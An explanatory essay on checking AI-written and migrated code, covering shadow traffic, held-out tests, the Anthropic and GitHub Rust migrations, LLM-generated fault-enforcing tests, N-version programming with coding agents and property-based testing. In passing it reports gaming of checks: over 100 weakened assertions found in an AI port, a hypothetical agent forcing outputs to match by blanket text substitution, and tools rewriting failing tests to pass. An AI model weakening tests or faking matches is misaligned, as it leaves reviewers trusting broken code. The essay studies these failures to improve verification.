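ProgramBench suggests a way around much of this by hiding the tests but letting the agent run the old program as often as it likes. Four of the models spent 23% to 34% of their actions running it. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found that exploring the original before writing any code was the best use of extra agents. A team that used helpers only for planning and exploration scored as well as one that used them at every stage, at half the cost. Beyond four helpers, adding more to verify the finished code made little difference. An agent that can run the old program can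 find the rounding rule by trying 20 cents itself, while the tester's examples stay secret.

When the code fails on a held-out input, the tester has to decide how much to tell the agent. "20 cents should give 1" is easy to act on, but it may lead the agent to add a special case for 20. "Exact halves round the wrong way" describes the cause, and the other held-out halves can still test the fix. If the agent needs the full example, the tester can easily replace it while the old program still runs, because that program can supply the answer for any new input. Replacing it is much harder if the old program is gone and the company has only a few hundred stored results.

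Even a bare "pass" or "fail" reveals information about the held-out inputs if the team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a faulty rewrite has a 5% chance of passing the held-out inputs. If agents produce 20 faulty rewrites that pass or fail independently, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Submitting versions until one passes therefore makes the check much weaker. The team should choose its best version using the working inputs, then run it once on the held-out inputs.

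## Comparing old and new on live traffic

A candidate that passes its final run can still fail on a request that no tester thought of. If the old program is a running service, its users send it such requests every day. The tester can copy these requests to the new program and compare its answers with the old program's, which users still receive. The copied requests are called *shadow traffic*.

### How shadow traffic works

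For the payment system, the process has six steps:

1. A small piece of code in front of the old system copies each incoming request, or a random share of them.
2. The old system answers the customer as usual, without waiting for the new one.
3. The new system processes the copy. Stand-ins replace the bank, the ledger and the email server, so it can't move money or write to anyone.
4. The harness compares the two replies, along with everything each system wrote or tried to write, and records the differences.
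5. Developers group the mismatches by cause, repair the new program, and keep the requests that exposed faults as tests.
6. Once somebody has explained every remaining mismatch, the new system begins to answer a small share of customers. The share grows over days or weeks, and a switch can send everyone back to the old system.

The third step causes the most trouble. Suppose an account holds $100 and its owner pays a bill of $80. The old program approves the payment, which leaves $20. If the new program then reads the balance, it finds $20 and refuses the same payment. The harness reports a mismatch even though both programs are correct. To prevent this, the harness can record what the old program read from the database and give the new program the same values. If the new program tries to read something the old one never read, the harness has no value to supply and should record a separate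 kind of mismatch.

Copied requests must not slow down the real service, so a harness will usually drop some of them when the new system falls behind. It should count the ones it drops, because the match rate leaves them out. If the new program hangs on very long requests, for example, those requests will be missing from the comparison and the match rate will be too high.

### Scientist and the cancelling of noise

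GitHub made this kind of comparison easy to add to ordinary code with Scientist, a library for the Ruby language that it announced in February 2016. For the fee code, a developer would write something like this:

```ruby
science "fee" do |experiment|
  experiment.use { old_fee(x) }
  experiment.try { new_fee(x) }
end
```

Scientist runs both functions, times them, compares their results and always returns the old one's result. If the new function raises an error, Scientist records it and the customer doesn't see it. In this basic form the two functions run one after the other, so the customer waits for both, and developers often run the experiment on only a share of requests. Scientist suits code that only reads data, because it doesn't block side effects, and a new payment function could charge the customer a second time.

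The library chooses at random which function runs first. The first one may load data into a cache, making the second look faster, or the data may change between the two calls. A random order spreads these effects over both functions.

A tester needs to know how many mismatches come from noise. Scientist's documentation suggests first comparing the old function with itself, as a tester would with any harness. Twitter's Diffy, released in 2015, makes that comparison continuously by sending each request to the new program and to two copies of the old one. If a field differs between the two old copies about as often as it differs between old and new, Diffy treats the difference as noise.

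Random differences in a noisy field can mask a real fault. Suppose the payment system returns its charges as a list in no fixed order, and two copies of the old program return different orders for 10% of payments. The faulty rewrite also gets one fee in eighty wrong, which raises the mismatch rate to about 11.1%. Over 1,000 payments, that is about 111 mismatches between old and new, compared with 100 between the two old copies. Chance alone often produces a gap that large, because the standard deviation of the gap is about 14. Over 10,000 payments, the counts are about 1,110 and 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 43, and the fault starts to be distinguishable from chance. Sorting the list before the comparison is much better, because then every mismatch is a wrong fee.

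### Anthropic's Messages API

The largest recent example is Anthropic's move of its Messages API from Python to Rust. This API is the main interface through which customers and Anthropic's own apps reach Claude. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that traffic grew roughly 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, and that the company wanted to use less processor time per request. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports a reduction of about 70%. If processor time is the limit, the same machines can then handle about 3.3 times as many requests (1/0.3).

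Claude wrote a first version of the core request path in about a week, but making it ready for production took months. Anthropic explains that moving a large program with a thorough test suite is like solving a Sudoku, where finding the solution is hard and checking it is easy. With a live system, checking can be the harder part, because users often rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic therefore used the existing Python API to verify the new one.

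In April, the Rust version passed about 98% of its tests. But its input processing, the work it does on a request before the model generates a response, matched the Python version's on only about a quarter of the production requests the team compared.

Both figures can be right because the first is a share of tests and the second is a share of requests. If the payment function has 50 tests and a rewrite fails only the one that checks the time written in the ledger, the rewrite passes 98% of its tests. But every payment writes a time to the ledger, so the rewrite matches the old program on no payments.

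Real requests also combine features that tests usually check one at a time, and small error rates add up when everything in a request has to match. If a request used 69 features, and the new program had an independent 98% chance of handling each correctly, the whole request would match only about 25% of the time (0.98⁶⁹). This is only an illustration, because real features aren't independent and a test pass rate doesn't measure the chance of handling a feature correctly.

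Neither figure measures the share of customers who would have had a bad answer. A difference in input processing may change nothing that a customer would notice, and a program can pass a test without being right. An audit of the project found more than 100 weakened assertions, such as the one in the ported test that accepts any fee above zero, and passing one of those is little evidence that the program is right. The Python API's answers to live requests don't have this problem, since nobody rewrote them for the new program.

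Comparing the two APIs end to end is also difficult because Claude can answer the same request differently each time, and running a large model twice is expensive. Anthropic avoided both problems by replaying model responses. The harness saves the response that the old version received from the model and feeds it to the new version, so the new version never calls the model.

The harness first compares what each version would have sent to the model. It then gives both versions the same saved response and compares what they return to the customer. The second comparison can pass even when the first fails. If the new version dropped a paragraph from the customer's message, the saved response would still be the model's answer to the full message, and the reply would look normal. The match rate for input processing therefore needs to be reported separately. The saved responses should also include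 failures, such as an answer that stops halfway, because successful responses don't test the code that handles errors.

Anthropic also had to avoid charging customers twice or reading their text. A shadow system can avoid the double charge by sending the new version's usage record to the harness instead of the billing system. The harness should then compare that record with the old version's, because an error in counting usage would make every bill wrong.

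A program can compare the text and report only where and how it differs. For example, it might report that the third message is 118 characters long in one version and 117 in the other. A developer or an AI agent can then invent a message with the same structure and try to reproduce the fault. The report could also include a hash of each text, to show whether two mismatches involve the same text. The hash needs a secret key, because otherwise anyone could compute the hash of a common word and look for it in the report.

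Teams of Claude agents tracked down the differences and fixed them. An engineer rejected one fix even though it made the outputs match. An invented example shows how a fix can make the outputs match and still be bad. Python writes the number 0.0000001 as `1e-07`, while a Rust library may write the same number as `1e-7`. An agent could make the outputs match by replacing `1e-7` with `1e-07` everywhere in the reply. But the reply may also contain text, so a customer who asked about the notation `1e-7` would get an answer that misquotes the question. A proper fix would change how the program formats numbers, or the team could decide to count the two forms as equal. A reviewer can't tell from the outputs alone which of these the agent did, so somebody has to read the change.

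### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub took a different approach when it moved the software that runs the agents in Copilot, its coding assistant, from TypeScript to Rust, replacing the old code a piece at a time in 128 pull requests. Node-API, an interface that lets JavaScript programs call compiled code, connected the finished Rust pieces to the remaining TypeScript. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports that the result was 800,000 lines of production Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and that GitHub kept shipping releases throughout.

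With this arrangement, a team can use parts of the new program before the whole is finished. When a release goes wrong, the developers have only a few recent replacements to examine. They can also test each piece on its own, which helps them catch small differences between the two languages that are easy to overlook. For example, JavaScript gives the length of "café" as 4, while Rust's usual length function counts bytes and gives 5. If a piece of code shortens text to a fixed length, a translation that uses the wrong count will cut some texts in a different place. Comparing the old and new versions of that piece on accented text would show the error immediately.

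The boundaries make it harder to improve the design along the way, because each new piece has to accept the same data as the old one until the pieces around it have been ported too. The code that carries data between the languages can also introduce faults. JavaScript's ordinary numbers can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³, so a Rust account number of 9,007,199,254,740,993 would arrive as 9,007,199,254,740,992 if the connecting code passed it as an ordinary number.

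GitHub's checks included automated tests and human review, but the size of the port limits how much people could have reviewed. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours, or 50 weeks of 40 hours, to read 800,000 lines once. Toub describes the port as mainly one developer's work. Unless many other people read the code, most of the checking must have come from the tests. How much they would catch depends on where their expected values came from and whether anyone tried them on code known to be wrong.

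According to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. That is about 15 cents a line, but it excludes the cost of reviewing and testing the code. Anthropic's code took a week to write and months to check, which suggests that this work can cost more than the tokens. Both companies also sell the AI that did the work, so their accounts are stronger evidence of how they organised a migration than of how few faults remained.

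### Moving users to the new system

A much smaller migration shows the usual sequence. An undated account on the personal site cuecoder describes how one engineer spent six weeks moving the busiest part of a gateway (a service that receives requests and passes them on) to Rust. The new code sat behind a *feature flag*, a setting that turns code on or off without a new release. The team sent it 5% of traffic as shadow traffic for a week, compared the outputs, and then let it answer a growing share of real requests, reaching 100% two weeks later.

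A gradual release limits how many people a fault can hurt, but somebody still has to notice the fault. Suppose the payment system handles 10,000 evenly spread payments a day, and the rewrite answers 1% of them and gets about one fee a day wrong by one cent. Nothing crashes and no customer complains, so the share rises to 100% on schedule, and then 125 fees a day are wrong. A team that watches only crashes and response times will miss this. Continuing the comparison after the switch helps, with the new system answering the customer and the old one processing the copy.

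It also makes sense to divide the traffic by customer instead of by request. Otherwise one customer's payments might alternate between the two systems, and a single statement could contain fees rounded in two ways.

A system can switch back to the old code automatically when the new code fails. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models from different companies, is adding a Rust core to its Python program. Python still handles authentication and routing, while Rust translates each request for the model's provider and sends it. A developer turns Rust on for one model at a time, and LiteLLM falls back to Python on any error. LiteLLM also labels each reply that came through Rust, so a developer investigating a complaint can tell which version handled the request.

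Such a fallback protects users from crashes but not from wrong answers, which don't raise an error and so don't trigger it. The team should also count the fallbacks, because a new program that fails on a fifth of its requests will look healthy to customers. With payments, an automatic fallback can charge a customer twice if the new system fails just after the bank has accepted a payment, because the old system will then send the payment again. Giving each payment a unique number and having the bank refuse repeats prevents the second charge.

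Switching back also requires the old program to read whatever the new one has written. If the new program stores amounts in a new format, the switch may stop working after the first day. The safest way to test this is to switch back on purpose while only a few customers are affected. Switching back doesn't undo payments already sent, so the system should record which version handled each one.

### Year-end runs, writes and quiet systems

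A trial can't test events that don't happen during it, such as a year-end run, so the rule of three gives no upper bound on their error rate. Sampling can also miss rare events that do happen. If the harness samples 5% of traffic, a type of request that arrives twice a day for a week has a 51% chance of being compared at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴), and a monthly report that runs once during the trial has a 5% chance. The harness should therefore copy every request of a rare type and sample only the common types.

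To test the year-end run, the tester can restore a copy of the database from last 31 December, set both programs' clocks to that date and run them on last year's inputs. If the company didn't save those inputs, it can keep the old system available through the new one's first year-end and compare the two then.

Writes are difficult for a different reason. The stand-in bank can return the reply that the real bank gave the old system, which is a fair test if the new system sends an identical request. But if the request differs even slightly, perhaps in the order of its fields, nobody knows whether the real bank would have accepted it. The tester then needs to use the bank's own test service or release the new system to very few customers.

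Requests that depend on earlier ones add another problem. Suppose a customer opens an account and then makes a payment from it. If the harness throws away the new system's writes, the account doesn't exist when the payment arrives. Giving the new system its own copy of the database solves this, but the two databases can diverge. If the new system charges a cent too little on one payment, the account's balance is a cent too high from then on, and every later balance is a mismatch. To limit the repeated mismatches, the tester can count only the first one for each account and replace the copy with a fresh one every night.

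Many systems also get too little traffic for this method. To show that the mismatch rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 requests from normal use with no mismatches. A company that handles 10,000 payments a day gets that many in a little over seven hours, but one that handles 40 a day needs 75 days and must start again if it repairs the code near the end.

A system with little traffic may still have a lot of stored data, which the tester can use instead of waiting for visitors. Downie's *Making the migration affordable* (2026) gives the example of DasBlog, a blogging program of roughly 40,000 lines that Downie began moving to a newer web framework in 2017. Old web addresses had to keep working, along with existing settings, themes, news feeds and passwords. On a small blog, years might pass before somebody follows a link to a particular old post, but the owner can list every address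 the blog has published and request each one from both versions in an afternoon. Passwords take more preparation because a well-designed system doesn't store them in readable form. The owner can create a few test accounts under the old version, including some with accented letters and very long passwords, and then try to log in to each under the new one.

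## New code with no older program to compare against

The owner of an old blog can compare any rewritten page with the old version, but a company that has an AI write its first payment system has no older program to compare against. Suppose the company's contract sets a fee of 2.5%, rounded to whole cents with exact halves going up, and the AI writes `round(x/40)`. For a payment of 100 cents, the code returns 2 instead of 3, and the company has no older program that would expose the error by returning 3.

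### Recording what the new code does

A developer can still follow Feathers's recipe, run the function and turn the result into a characterisation test:

`assert fee(100) == 2`

In an old system, a test like this records a fee that customers have been paying for years, which is a reason to keep it. New code has no such history. The test will still fail if a later edit changes the fee, but its expected result is today's mistaken fee. When somebody reads the contract and corrects the function, the test will also fail, and that person will have to work out whether the test or the correction is wrong.

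Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call this a *fault-enforcing test*, meaning one that passes on faulty code and fails once somebody corrects the fault. Their October study measured how often a language model writes such tests. It used 145 pull requests from three large Python projects: SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. For each one, the team did the following:

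1. Plant small faults in the functions that the pull request changed and in neighbouring methods. This produced 60,780 faulty versions.
2. Keep a fault only if the project's own tests missed it and a language model could write a test that caught it.
3. Show Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, and ask for a test that runs the changed lines. The model had up to six turns to get the test to pass.
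4. Run the finished test on both the faulty code and the correct code.

| Kind of test | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so a call with the default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required this error.

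The usual rule for accepting generated tests contributes to the problem. Most tools keep a test only if it passes on the code the model was given, so they treat a test that exposes a fault as broken and revise or discard it. The table includes fault-revealing tests only because the researchers kept tests that still failed after the sixth turn.

The team then followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests. At the end, between 83% and 91% of them, depending on the project, still enforced their fault. These rates are less surprising given that nobody in the simulation was looking for the faults. Nearly all the other tests dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code for another reason. The projects' own tests eventually caught the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

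These figures don't show how many generated tests are wrong in an ordinary project, because every piece of code in the study contained a fault. The faults were also artificial, and nobody reviewed the tests. A reviewer might well have questioned a test that requires the default settings to fail. A stronger model might detect more faults, but it can't report them if the tool accepts only passing tests.

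An earlier study, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024), found a similar result with four models on code from 24 Java projects. The models' expected values mostly followed what the code did, not what it was meant to do. The models did better when the tests had meaningful names, probably because a name like `fee_rounds_half_up` contains part of the requirement.

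Models don't always copy the code they are given, though. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, made small changes to the behaviour of published contest programs and asked eight models to write tests for the changed versions. About a fifth of the 119,163 tests failed, and more than 99% of those would have passed on the original program. The models seem to have expected the program they knew from training. Those tests are wrong if the change was intentional, but they reveal the mistake if it wasn't. A model might likewise expect a fee of 3 on 100 cents because most languages round 2.5 up. Its test would fail, and a tool that changed the test to expect 2 would remove the only sign of the fault. The tool should show the failure to a person instead, as Charoosaei and colleagues also recommend.

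### Another program that does the same job

Even if a new program has no older version, there may be another program that does the same job and can serve as a reference. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler from scratch in early 2026. The work took two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of Rust. The agents had no internet access, but they could run GCC, a mature C compiler, and compare its results with their own.

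At first, each agent could work on a different failing test from existing compiler test suites. But compiling the Linux kernel is one enormous job, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini therefore wrote a harness that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in that selection; if it didn't, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. Halving the selection each time would find a single faulty file among 1,024 in ten builds. Different agents could then work on faults in different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler had compiled two particular files, so the agents also had to search for pairs.

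The harness checked whether the finished kernel worked rather than comparing the compilers' machine code, which can differ even when both compilers are correct. This avoids false alarms, but it would miss a fault in a driver that the test machine never loads.

The finished compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most suites. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, it still needed GCC to compile the 16-bit code that starts Linux. A final run without GCC would expose this dependence.

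For a smaller program, the other tool might be a spreadsheet or an open-source library. The tester must first check whether that tool follows the same rules. Excel's ROUND function turns 2.5 into 3, so a spreadsheet would expose the fee fault. Another Python program that calls `round` would have the same fault.

### A simple model as the reference

If no other program does the same job, developers can write a second, much simpler one to serve as the reference. Amazon did this for Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies to it and no "forbid" rule does. The developers wrote this logic twice, once as fast Rust code for production and once as a short model in Lean, a language that also supports computer-checked proofs. They proved facts about the model, such as that a matching forbid rule always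 overrides any permit rules. They then generated random rules and requests and looked for cases where the Rust code and the model gave different results.

Cedar's developers reported in 2024 that they found four bugs while writing the proofs and 21 more with the help of random testing, partly against the model and partly against general properties.

A model like this can be slow and can leave out things such as caching, so it can be short enough for a person to read closely. That makes the method attractive for AI-written code, although people wrote both versions of Cedar. A reviewer who can't check thousands of lines of production code may be able to check a model of a few hundred. For the fee, the model takes one line of Python, using exact fractions:

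`floor(Fraction(x, 40) + Fraction(1, 2))`

The reference function adds one half and rounds down, as the contract requires. The company's real function might also look up discounts, convert currencies and write to a ledger, but it must return the same number for a payment with no discount or currency conversion. If the same AI writes both functions, a person should at least check the reference.

### Comparing several AI-written versions

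A company can also ask an AI for the same program many times and see whether the answers agree. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, describe a system called DiffCodeGen that does this in four steps:

1. Generate 18 candidate programs from one request.
2. Fuzz one of them to collect inputs that reach different parts of its code.
3. Run all 18 on those inputs and calculate, for each pair, the share of inputs on which they differ.
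4. Sort the candidates into two groups by behaviour, and choose the most central program in the larger group.

On a benchmark of contest problems, this raised the share of problems that models solved by 0.5 to 13.5 percentage points. GPT-4o mini, an older model, went from 40.9% to 54.4%, while GPT-5 nano went from 82.5% to 87.1% on a different set of problems. Most of the benefit came from the first few candidates. GPT-4.1 nano gained 4.5 points with four candidates and 7 points with 18.

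The method relies on correct programs outnumbering programs that share any one mistake. Suppose 12 of the 18 candidates for the fee function use `round(x/40)` and 6 add one half and round down. If the fuzzer never tries an amount like 20 or 100 cents, all 18 return the same results. If it does, the 12 outvote the 6 and the company gets the wrong function. The disagreement is then more useful than the vote, because it shows that the developer needs to check what the contract says about a payment of 100 cents.

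Silva and Perera (2026), in *BACE*, also have the model write tests, but they don't assume that the tests are right. Their system gives every program and every test a *belief*, the estimated probability that it is correct, which starts at 20%. It treats the one to three worked examples in the problem statement as certain. The belief in a program then changes according to what it passes:

| Result | Belief in the program afterwards |
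|---|---|
| Passes a worked example | 56% |
| Fails a worked example | 0% |
| Passes an AI-written test with a belief of 20% | 23% |
| Fails an AI-written test with a belief of 20% | 19% |

These figures follow from the paper's formulas and settings but leave out a damping factor that can make each step smaller. The system updates its estimate of how likely each test is to be correct in a similar way, based on which programs pass it. The model then revises the programs and the tests in turn, over ten rounds.

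With the open model GPT-OSS-120b, BACE solved 72.5% of 80 recent problems, compared with 57.5% when the model answered once. AgentCoder, an earlier system that repairs code until it passes AI-written tests, solved only 52.1%, apparently because wrong tests led it to break correct programs. It is less clear how much BACE's own tests contributed. On the 37 hardest problems, revising programs using only the worked examples solved 41.4%, and the full system solved 49.6%. The difference is three problems, and the full system's score varied by about two problems between runs.

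Much of the checking depends on the worked examples, so they need to be ones that incorrect versions of the function would fail. Every version passes if the example in the fee contract is a 25-cent fee on a $10 payment. With a 3-cent fee on a $1 payment as the example, the belief that `round(x/40)` is correct drops to zero immediately.

### What agreement is worth when two versions share faults

Suppose two versions of a program are each wrong on 1% of inputs. Over a million inputs, each gives 10,000 wrong answers. If their errors are independent, the second version will be wrong on 1% of the inputs the first gets wrong, so both will be wrong on 100 inputs. Comparing them then exposes at least 99% of each version's errors.

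Now suppose the same mistake in both versions causes 8,000 of each version's wrong answers, and the other 2,000 are not shared. The comparison then exposes only 20% of each version's errors. If the versions share all their mistakes, it exposes none. The table assumes that when both versions are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

| Faults | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Errors exposed in each version | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
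|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 19,800 | 99% | 0.01% |
| Mostly shared | 8,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 0.8% |
| Entirely shared | 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 1% |

The rule of three limits only how often the versions disagree. If they agree on 3,000 random inputs, they probably disagree on fewer than 0.1% of all inputs, but both could still be wrong on 1% if they share all their faults.

A tester who knows the right answers for some inputs can measure the overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a September 2026 paper, measures it as the share of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one of them is wrong. In the example above, this share is 0.5% for independent faults (100 of 19,900), 67% for mostly shared ones and 100% for entirely shared ones.

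### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *N-version programming*, which predates AI-written code, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. Engineers hoped the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

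Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program in Pascal without talking to one another. The program took radar readings and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile, using 15 conditions that were mostly about geometry. Each version first had to pass 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

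Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. If the versions had failed independently at the rates observed, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) attributes most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mostly in the geometry.

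Supporters of N-version programming attacked the result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused critics of misdescribing their work and stressed that it had tested only one hypothesis, statistical independence. Rejecting independence is a much narrower claim than saying that several versions are no better than one. It is still fair to object that the programmers were students and that an acceptance test of 200 cases is light.

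Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions of extremely reliable software fail independently. If two versions each fail once in a million inputs, independence predicts a joint failure once in a trillion. By the rule of three, confirming that would take about three trillion test cases without a joint failure.

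### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases. On a million new random cases, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

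Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger when the points lie almost on a straight line. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

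Taking the majority answer from three versions still reduced failures. Across every possible group of three, the average number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single version, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions.

One very bad version failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the 387 average failures, so outvoting it explains most of the improvement. Voting removed the mistakes that only one version made, and the failures that remained are close to what one shared mistake would produce. If 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 cases, then 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups contain at least two of them and fail on all 419. That gives an average of 131, which is what the researchers measured.

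Choosing a better agent worked at least as well as voting. OpenAI's Codex passed the acceptance cases in 11 of its 15 attempts, and none of those 11 programs failed in the main test.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a larger study of ordinary programming problems. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests and measured whether these failed on the same inputs. In 66% of pairs, the overlap in failures was significantly greater than chance, and it was even greater on extreme inputs such as the largest allowed values.

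Some of that overlap could arise because certain inputs are inherently hard, but it still reduced the benefit of voting. Majority voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five versions came from the same model, that share was only 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS-120b, which scored 0.98. The strongest pair, GPT-OSS-120b with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97.

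Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values in it were arranged.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

The overlap is not limited to code:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a June 2025 paper, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found substantial agreement on wrong answers. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.
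- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. The average correlation was 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

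The studies differ on whether stronger models share fewer errors. On multiple-choice questions, more accurate models had more errors in common. In Nogueira's study of programs, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, perhaps because they avoided the simple mistakes that weak models share. Both findings may be right, because a program can be wrong in many more ways than an answer to a four-option question. Neither study covers today's strongest models.

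For a company checking new code, a second AI version is cheap and worth having, preferably from a different model. A mismatch between the two versions gives the tester something specific to investigate. Agreement is much weaker evidence of correctness than it would be between independent versions, particularly on the unusual inputs where the tester most needs help. For example, all the AI versions of the fee function could easily use `round`, and they would then agree even if `round` were the wrong choice.

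### Expected results from the requirements

The tester can give a model only the written requirement, have it write a function that calculates the expected result, and compare that result with what the program does. Because the model never sees the program's code, it can't copy the code's faults.

In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) tested five models on ten real bugs from a Java library. They used the developers' fix for each bug to describe the correct behaviour in plain language, then gave each model the description without the code. They also wrote a reference version of each requirement. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the reference on 89% of test cases and with the library's code on 86%. Four of the five models agreed more often with the reference than with the library's code. All five handled a rule about time zones perfectly, but none did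 well on a rule that chose a number's type by counting its digits.

Ten bugs are too few to conclude much from the three-point difference, and these are not the strongest current models. The set-up also made the task easier, because people who had already seen the fix wrote the requirements. An ordinary requirement often leaves out the detail that matters. For example, "Charge 2.5%, in whole cents" doesn't specify how to round exact half cents, so a model would have to guess.

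Even the best result, 89%, means that about one expected value in nine was wrong. When the code's output doesn't match the expected value, the tester should therefore check the requirement as well as the code. Some of the failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment came from a specification that didn't make clear which of two angles to compare with a limit. The two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave different results with the program's rounding tolerance. Similarly, if two models read the fee requirement and one expects a fee of 2 cents on a $1 payment while the other expects 3, the company has found a gap in its contract.

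### Properties that every correct answer must have

A tester often knows rules that the right answer must follow without knowing the answer itself. A sorted list must be in order and contain the same items as the original. Compressing a file and then restoring it must return the original file. In *property-based testing*, a program generates many random inputs and checks rules like these on each one.

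Checking one rule is rarely enough. A sorting function that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule that its output must be in order. A compressor and its decompressor can misunderstand the file format in the same way and still restore every file, even though no other program can read the compressed versions. The tester therefore needs several rules that catch different mistakes, and can deliberately add faults to the code to see which ones the rules miss.

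For the fee function f, two properties follow from the contract:

1. The fee is within half a cent of the exact amount: |40·f(x) − x| ≤ 20.
2. Adding 40 cents to a payment adds exactly one cent to the fee: f(x + 40) = f(x) + 1.

The second is a *metamorphic relation*, a rule that connects the outputs for two related inputs. It holds because 2.5% of 40 cents is exactly one cent, and the contract treats every exact half the same way.

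| Version | Within half a cent | 40 cents more adds one cent |
|---|---|---|
| Halves go up: `(25*x + 500)//1000` | Holds | Holds |
| Halves go down: `(25*x + 499)//1000` | Holds | Holds |
| Halves go to the even number: `round(x/40)` | Holds | Fails |
| Always rounds up: `ceil(x/40)` | Fails | Holds |
| Always charges nothing: `0` | Fails | Fails |

The AI's version fails the second property whenever the fee before rounding ends in exactly half a cent. It charges nothing on 20 cents, 2 cents on 60 and 2 cents on 100, so the fee rises by two cents and then doesn't rise at all. One amount in 40 breaks the rule, so testing 120 random amounts has a 95% chance of exposing the fault. The tester doesn't need to know the correct fee for any of them.

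Someone still has to check the properties against the contract. If the contract required rounding halves to the nearest even number, the second property would be false, and a correct program would fail it.

The second property determines every fee once the fees on payments from 0 to 39 cents are known. In that range, the first property requires a fee of 0 below 20 cents and 1 cent above it, and allows either at exactly 20 cents. So only two functions satisfy both properties, one that rounds half-cents up and one that rounds them down. A single worked example in the contract, with a one-cent fee on a 20-cent payment, rules out rounding down.
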